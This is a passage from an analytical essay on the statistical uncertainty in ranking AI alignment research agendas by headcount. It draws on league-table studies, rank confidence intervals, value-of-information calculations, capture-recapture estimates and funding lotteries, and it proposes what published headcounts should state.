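In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) put uncertainty intervals around the ranks in several British and American rankings of schools and hospitals, and found that most of the rankings supported only coarse distinctions.

One of their datasets covers the A-level results (the exams English pupils take at about 18) of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. After adjusting for the students' earlier exam results, they plotted a random sample of 75 institutions and estimated that about two thirds of all possible pairs could not be told apart. By a similar standard, half of the pairs among the nine agendas can't be told apart. That share is lower, but it makes agendas look easier to rank than they are, because the nine cover a wide range of sizes and a random nine from the *Shallow review* would include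 more near-ties.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at deaths after heart bypass operations in New York State, which published figures for 87 named surgeons. Among the first 17 on the list, the death rate, adjusted for patients' health, ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half. Other researchers had reported that 46% of the state's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year, and took this as a sign that the adjustment was poor. The two thought so much movement was inevitable when people with broadly similar performance are ranked.

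A third example used teenage conception rates in Scotland's health board areas. A model that pulled each area's estimate towards the average made the estimates more accurate but the ranks even more uncertain, because it moved the areas closer together. Shrinking agenda headcounts towards their average should likewise give a better estimate of each agenda's size and show that the order is less certain than the raw counts suggest.

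Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied their method to 25,730 treatments at 52 British fertility clinics in 1994–95. Adjusted live birth rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment. Eighteen clinics differed significantly from the national average, and the researchers could confidently place all of these in the top or bottom half. But they could confidently place only five clinics in the top quarter and one in the bottom quarter.

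Small clinics were the hardest to rank, as small agendas often are. Southmead General ranked sixth from the top with a success rate of 21.5%, but it had started only 82 treatments, too few to place it confidently even in the top half. A large clinic's rank can also be uncertain if many others have similar success rates. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom after 1,315 treatments, with an interval from 15th to 36th.

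Changes in rank were just as hard to interpret. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places in a year when its rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, which was not a significant change. Small agendas will probably make similar jumps between two editions of a list. If an agenda's recorded headcount goes from five to three, it could move ahead of a dozen others in a ranking of neglected agendas even though no one has left.

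In these studies, statisticians can calculate a clinic's error because it comes mainly from chance in a known number of treatments, whereas anyone ranking agendas has to judge how large the error in a headcount is. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter nevertheless conclude that even adjusted school rankings should serve only as "screening instruments". For agendas, that would mean using a ranking to choose which ones to count properly, not which one to fund.

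### Finer categories make worse rankings

Some rankings pass these tests. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) found that a ranking of countries by reading scores on PISA, a large international test of school pupils, is fairly reliable. Estonia came first among 36 countries, and its true place is between first and sixth with 95% confidence. Only seven countries could plausibly be in the top three. The scores of the countries at the top and bottom are far apart compared with the errors.

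They also ranked places in the United States by the adult incomes of children from poorer families. For the 50 most populous commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work), the ranking was again informative, placing San Francisco in the top two. It was much less informative for all 741 zones and largely uninformative for counties. For census tracts, which have a few thousand residents each, the intervals were far too wide to support any conclusion about single tracts.

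In an experiment around Seattle, researchers helped low-income families move to tracts whose estimated mobility was in roughly the top third. When Mogstad and colleagues applied that rule to the area's 397 tracts, they could not exclude any tract from the true top third, even the one with the lowest estimate. They warned that a neighbourhood's high-mobility label might reflect noise.

Counting errors can change a ranking of alignment agendas more easily than a ranking of countries by population because agendas, like census tracts, are small. Splitting interpretability into a dozen agendas makes the list more useful to someone choosing a project, but each agenda then has fewer people and a less certain boundary, and the agendas are closer in size. The ranking of the finest categories is therefore the least reliable, although it is often what a funder most wants to know.

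Mogstad and colleagues find a range for an area's rank by testing how it differs from every other area, then counting how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. In an example with five areas, one is clearly better than Trenton and one is clearly worse, so Trenton ranks somewhere from second to fourth. *csranks* (2024) describes free software that does this for any set of estimates with standard errors.

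A simplified version for the nine agendas counts one agenda as clearly smaller than another if the chance that it is smaller is at least 97.5%. No agenda is clearly smaller than natural abstractions, and only learning dynamics, guaranteed-safe AI and reverse engineering are clearly larger, so natural abstractions could rank anywhere from first (smallest) to sixth. Weak-to-strong generalisation could rank anywhere from first to eighth. These intervals are wider than the simulated ones partly because the test is stricter.

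The narrower simulated intervals are also suspect. Mogstad and colleagues show that closely related simulated intervals can miss the true rank too often when some of the true values are close. This happens because every run starts from the recorded estimates. If the compiler happened to undercount an agenda, every run centres on that low count and tends to rank the agenda too near the top. The rank intervals in the table are right only if Arb Research's ranges fairly summarise what is known about each agenda. If the ranges are noisy counts with a margin added, the correct intervals are wider.

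### When solvability is uncertain too

Ranking agendas by marginal value also brings in uncertainty about solvability, which makes the order even less certain. In *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, freedomandutility (2022) pointed out that 80,000 Hours had warned readers that some of its example scores "could easily be wrong by a couple of points", and argued that an error that large could put factory farming level with AI, or land use reform above biosecurity.

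Joseph Bloom replied in the comments that the uncertainty wasn't wide enough to change the ranking of causes, except within each tier. He thought problems threatening human survival were so much larger in scale than others that the uncertainty intervals didn't overlap.

The nine agendas partly support Bloom's view, as long as the differences in headcount are very large. Suppose all nine are equally important, returns are logarithmic, and each agenda's solvability has the same median and an independent tenfold range. The chance that one more person would do more good in natural abstractions than in reverse engineering is still 99.9%, and the chance for natural abstractions over guaranteed-safe AI falls from 99% to 95%. For closer pairs, headcount is little help in ranking them. The chance falls from 76% to 69% for heuristic explanations over weak-to-strong generalisation, and from 66% to 60%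 for learning dynamics over guaranteed-safe AI.

This assumes that an agenda's solvability is unrelated to its size. If researchers tend to join the most promising agendas, even the order of the tiers could reverse.

### What would overturn the result

Narrower ranges would settle the order of some close pairs. To be 95% sure that heuristic explanations is smaller than weak-to-strong generalisation, a compiler who kept the same medians would have to narrow both ranges from tenfold to about 2.7-fold, for example to 1.9–5.2 people for the first and 3.9–10.3 for the second. For agendas this small, narrowing them this much may take only a few emails. But better counting would also move the medians, and it might show that the two agendas are the same size, in which case more precision would not rank one above the other.

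Shared errors would make the order more certain. If the errors for heuristic explanations and weak-to-strong generalisation are independent, the chance that heuristic explanations is the smaller agenda is 76%. That chance rises to 84% if half of the error variance is shared, and to 99% if nine tenths is. Misfiling between the two agendas lowers it, to 72% if the log errors have a correlation of −0.5.

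The ranges could also be too narrow. Arb Research used only public information, and warns that its review is therefore "off by some additional unknown factor". If the true headcount falls inside the published range only 50% of the time instead of 90%, the chance that guaranteed-safe AI is smaller than reverse engineering drops from 98% to 80%, and the chance that natural abstractions is smaller than guaranteed-safe AI drops from 99% to 83%. Only the widest gaps would remain reliable, such as the one between natural abstractions and reverse engineering, where natural abstractions would still have a 98% chance of being smaller.

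However, a critic needs some reason for widening the ranges, as Thomas Kwa pointed out in reply to freedomandutility. Anyone can allow a 20% chance that a model is wrong in some random way, and repeat this on each result until every option is equally likely to be best.

The published range for guaranteed-safe AI is 10 to 100 people. Under the lognormal model, the chance that the true headcount is 1 or less is below one in a million, but McAleese's count for nearly the same agenda is 1 without LawZero and 11 with it. A count of 1 would move guaranteed-safe AI from the second highest of the nine agendas to the lowest, and a count of 11 would put it seventh, just above data poisoning defence. A simulation that varies the number of people within a fixed definition does not capture this kind of change, so anyone using the tiers should first check that each agenda has the same boundaries in every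 source.

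## Whether better counting would change a decision

A more accurate headcount is useful to a funder or researcher only if it might change what they do. A funder who would make the same grant under every plausible headcount gains nothing from a better count. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *value of information*, that value depends on how likely the information is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be.

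Health economists use this idea to decide which studies to pay for. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three treatments and five equally likely scenarios. Treatment Y does the most good on average, 13 units of health, but is the best treatment in only two scenarios. Someone who knew the true scenario could pick the best treatment every time and average 15 units, so perfect information is worth 2 units. Real studies provide imperfect information, so a study that costs more than this isn't worth doing. Although Y is the wrong choice 60% of the time, removing all doubt would improve the average outcome by only 15%.

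### One grant and two agendas

Suppose a funder can pay for one researcher and has to choose between two equally important and solvable agendas. Agenda B has four people. Agenda A is equally likely to have two or eight, because the compiler can't tell whether a company's team of six works on it. The table shows the value of the grant, assuming an additional researcher adds value of 1/N, where N is the number of people on the agenda (own calculation).

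| Choice | If A has 2 people | If A has 8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Fund B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Count A first, then choose | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Without a better count, the funder should choose A. Finding out whether the team of six counts toward A raises the average value of the grant by 20%, so for a grant of $100,000 it is worth up to $20,000. If B had ten people instead of four, A would be the better choice whether or not the team counted, so finding out would be worth nothing, even though A's headcount would be just as uncertain.

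The same calculation works for an agenda with a published range of 1 to 10 FTEs. The next table compares that agenda with competing agendas of known size (own calculation, using the earlier lognormal distribution and assuming marginal value is proportional to 1/N).

| People on the rival agenda | Chance that a perfect count changes the choice | Gain in expected value | Most the count is worth on a $100,000 grant |
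|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 17% | $17,000 |
| 5 | 26% | 4% | $4,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.3% | $300 |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.001% | Under $1 |

The last row resembles a case from charity evaluation. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* estimates the value of knowing the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Research to find this out would be worth funding only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times the cost of the research, because GiveDirectly is almost certainly less cost-effective than the other charities in the comparison.

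### When more counting pays

Hilton stopped counting after two days because a better estimate seemed unlikely to change any decision. This is plausible for the field as a whole, because every number in Hilton's interval led to the same conclusion.

For a small agenda, a better count can change a funding decision and cost very little. One comment from Alex Altair replaced a range of 1 to 10 FTEs with 2. Asking an agenda's leader and getting an answer might take half an hour of people's time, worth perhaps $50. At that cost, and with a $100,000 grant, it is worth asking if the rival agenda has ten people or fewer, but not if it has 30 (own calculation from the table, treating the reply as accurate).

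The funder doesn't need to do this calculation each time. *When To Find More Information*, a post by someone who wrote a dissertation on value of information, advises almost everyone not to use its quantitative tools. One of the post's simpler tests is "If you knew more, would you change your decision?" A comment by the same person also recommends starting with information that is easy to get. Someone considering a career in finance might learn enough from a 15-minute conversation with someone in the field to rule it out, without spending a summer on an internship.

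A leader's reply is imperfect information, because leaders may count only their own team and have some interest in the answer. A small number makes the agenda look neglected, and a large one makes it look established. Asking for names and shares of working time gives the funder something to check. It makes sense to ask only about the few agendas the money might move between, rather than all 74 in the *Shallow review*.

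### Importance and solvability are uncertain too

The best argument against counting more carefully is that the headcount is only one of three uncertain factors. If importance, solvability and headcount each have a 90% range spanning a factor of ten, a perfect headcount narrows the range of their product only from 54-fold to 26-fold (own calculation, assuming independent lognormal errors).

The range is still 26-fold, but its width is a poor guide to whether the headcount is worth knowing. If two agendas look identical, with the same tenfold range on all three factors, a funder who picks one at random has a 50% chance of picking the better one. Learning only the two headcounts raises that chance to 70% and the expected value of the grant by 38%. The gain is much smaller if one agenda already looks more promising on the other two factors (own calculation, same assumptions).

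| Lead of one agenda on importance × solvability | Gain from knowing both headcounts exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 3 times | 3.5% |
| 10 times | 0.1% |

A funder who already thinks one agenda is ten times as promising as another can ignore the exact headcounts if the recorded ranges are similar. A precise count is most useful when two agendas otherwise seem about equally worth funding.

In this example, learning the exact importance or solvability of both agendas would help as much as learning their headcounts. But headcount is the only one of the three that you can learn by sending a message. No one can look up what share of an agenda's problem a doubling of effort would solve. Fenwick and colleagues recommend subtracting the cost of research from its value when choosing what to study, and by that standard it may be right to start with headcount even if it accounts for only a third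 of the uncertainty. After a few messages, the headcount will be known well enough, and any further effort should go into the other two factors.

### Estimating how many people both lists missed

An agenda's leader may not know everyone elsewhere who works on the same problem. If two people compile lists separately, the overlap can be used to estimate how many names are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture because zoologists developed it for counting animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count the marked ones in a second catch.

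It also works for people who are hard to count. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes a study that gave out 1,274 winter hats in eight cities. Interviewers then visited places where people inject drugs and asked those they met whether they had received one. The smaller the share who had, the larger the population must be relative to the number of hats.

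For an agenda, suppose one list has eight names, another has six, and three names are on both. The second list found three of the first list's eight people, so it seems to find about 3/8 of the agenda. Its six names are then 3/8 of the total, which makes the total 16:

estimated total = 8 × 6 / 3 = 16

The two lists contain 11 different people, so an estimate of 16 implies that five more are missing from both. With four shared names instead of three, the estimate would be 8 × 6 / 4, or 12, and the lists would contain ten of those people. A compiler who fails to notice that two spellings belong to the same researcher could therefore raise the estimate from 12 to 16.

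This simple formula tends to overestimate when the lists are short. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

(8 + 1) × (6 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 14.75

That is about 15 people, and with four shared names the corrected estimate is 11.6. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* uses Chapman's formula to estimate how many cases of disease were missing from both laboratory records and official notifications. The estimate here is still rough because the lists are so short. Its standard error is about 3.4 people when three names are shared (own calculation from the usual variance formula).

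McIntyre, Fellows and colleagues (2022) give four assumptions behind the two-list method in *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*: the population doesn't change between the lists, nobody is misidentified, being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, and everyone is equally likely to be listed. They think the first can roughly hold if the time between lists is short, but that the other three are unlikely to hold.

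Well-known researchers violate the last assumption because they are likely to be on both lists, which makes the lists overlap too much. Suppose an agenda has 20 researchers. Five are well known, each with a 90% chance of being on each list, and the other 15 each have a 20% chance. Each list will have 7.5 names on average, and about 4.65 of them will be on both, mostly the well-known ones. The formula gives 7.5 × 7.5 / 4.65, or about 12 people instead of 20 (own calculation). The lists already contain about ten different names, so the estimate adds only about two of the ten missing people.

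Using the same sources has a similar effect. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers, so the registers probably overlap more than independent ones would. McAleese's list and the *Shallow review* both rely on public information, so an estimate from their overlap would probably be too low.

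Other mistakes push the estimate up. Two lists that draw on different employers, such as universities and companies, will share few names even if together they include nearly everyone. Listing people under the wrong agenda also raises the estimate. If two of the eight names on the first list don't belong there and aren't on the second, removing them lowers the simple estimate from 16 to 12 (own calculation).

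*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that analysts with only two lists can't test whether the lists are independent. With a third, they can compare the number of people on all three with the number they would expect if everyone were equally easy to find. In the 20-person example, a third list made in the same way would put about 3.8 people on all three, compared with 2.9 if everyone had the same chance of being listed (own calculation). This difference of about one person could easily be luck, so for small agendas capture-recapture is more useful as a warning that people are missing than as a replacement for the count.

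### Choosing agendas when the counts may be wrong

A funder who can't improve the counts can still choose a rule that depends less on them. Three possible rules are to fund the agenda with the lowest count, split the money equally among the three lowest, or split it in proportion to each agenda's chance of being among the three smallest.

Of the nine agendas ranked earlier, brain-like AGI safety has the lowest median, 2.2 people. The table shows how much of the budget each rule would move if that agenda's range were two or three times as high and the other eight were unchanged (own calculation, assuming equal importance and solvability).

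| Rule | Share for brain-like AGI safety at first | Budget moved if its count doubles | Budget moved if its count triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the lowest count | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Divide equally among the lowest three | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Divide by chance of being among the smallest three | 32% | 9% | 18% |

The first rule depends most on the exact count. Multiplying the count for brain-like AGI safety by just over 1.4 would move the whole grant. If the grant funds a tier, a correction has no effect unless it moves an agenda across the tier's boundary, in which case a third of the money moves. Dividing the grant by probability depends least on the exact count, because it has no such boundary and a small correction never moves a large sum.

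However, the rule's allocation depends on the width of the ranges. Weak-to-strong generalisation gets 11% of the money and asymptotic guarantees 4%, although their medians are almost the same. The rule can therefore give more money to an agenda because it is badly documented.

Spreading the money also lowers its expected marginal value. If the funder is hiring one researcher and the ranges are right, the loss compared with choosing the agenda with the lowest count is 13% for a random agenda from the tier and 21% for one drawn by probability (own calculation, with marginal value proportional to 1/N). Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove more generally that if a funder trusts a complete set of probabilities, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery.

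They argue for randomising when the funder has ranges but no trustworthy probabilities within them. Natural abstractions and heuristic explanations each have a range of 1 to 10 people, so a funder who always picks natural abstractions might be picking the larger one every time. Tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of picking the smaller. For longer lists, their method likewise maximises the number of top candidates the funder can expect to select in the worst case the ranges allow.

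A funder filling several posts has a simpler reason to spread them across agendas, because each new researcher makes a small agenda less neglected. At the median counts, placing one researcher in each of the three smallest agendas achieves 8% more than placing all three in brain-like AGI safety (own calculation, assuming logarithmic returns).

The Swiss National Science Foundation has used lotteries for research proposals near its funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to decide which proposals enter the draw. The foundation would calculate each proposal's average rank and a 50% interval around it, fund proposals clearly above the line, reject those clearly below it, and draw lots among the rest. Heyard and colleagues describe the 50% interval as a political choice, made to keep the lotteries small.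 A wider interval would leave more decisions to chance.

Choosing from a whole list by lottery would throw away useful information. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, examined 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024, and compared ways of choosing some of them for extra places. Papers chosen by their average review score received more citations than papers chosen by lottery. But such rankings are unreliable near the cut-off. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Together, these findings show that a ranking can be too noisy to settle close cases and still be better than chance, though they don't show that headcounts predict where a researcher will do most good.

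### What a published count should state

One careful count can inform many decisions. In Fenwick and colleagues' example, information worth 2 units of health for one patient is worth 943 units for 100 patients a year over five years, after discounting later benefits. A headcount goes out of date faster than most medical evidence, but several funders and dozens of job-seekers may use it in the meantime, provided they know what the number means.

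The table lists what each entry should include, with an invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inclusion rule | Paid researchers working on the agenda's technical problems, whatever their motive; no students or operations staff |
| Date | Average from January to June 2026 |
| Range and its meaning | 4 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 3 to 6 that covers missing people and uncertain working time |
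| People in several agendas | Split by the share of time they report, so that totals add up |
| Who confirmed it | The agenda's leader, by email in July 2026; two academics on the list didn't reply |

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, states its inclusion rule clearly in its 2026 study of the AI workforce. It counts only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI, and separates them from jobs that merely use AI tools. It also states that its data are US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

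Arb Research's *Methodology* page likewise gives exact dates for the 2025 review, which covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. It also warns readers not to conclude much from a researcher's absence, but it doesn't explain how to read the FTE ranges.

The compiler should also publish names and shares of time for people who agree to it. Another compiler could then remove duplicates, apply a different inclusion rule, or compare the list with a new one to estimate how many people are missing.
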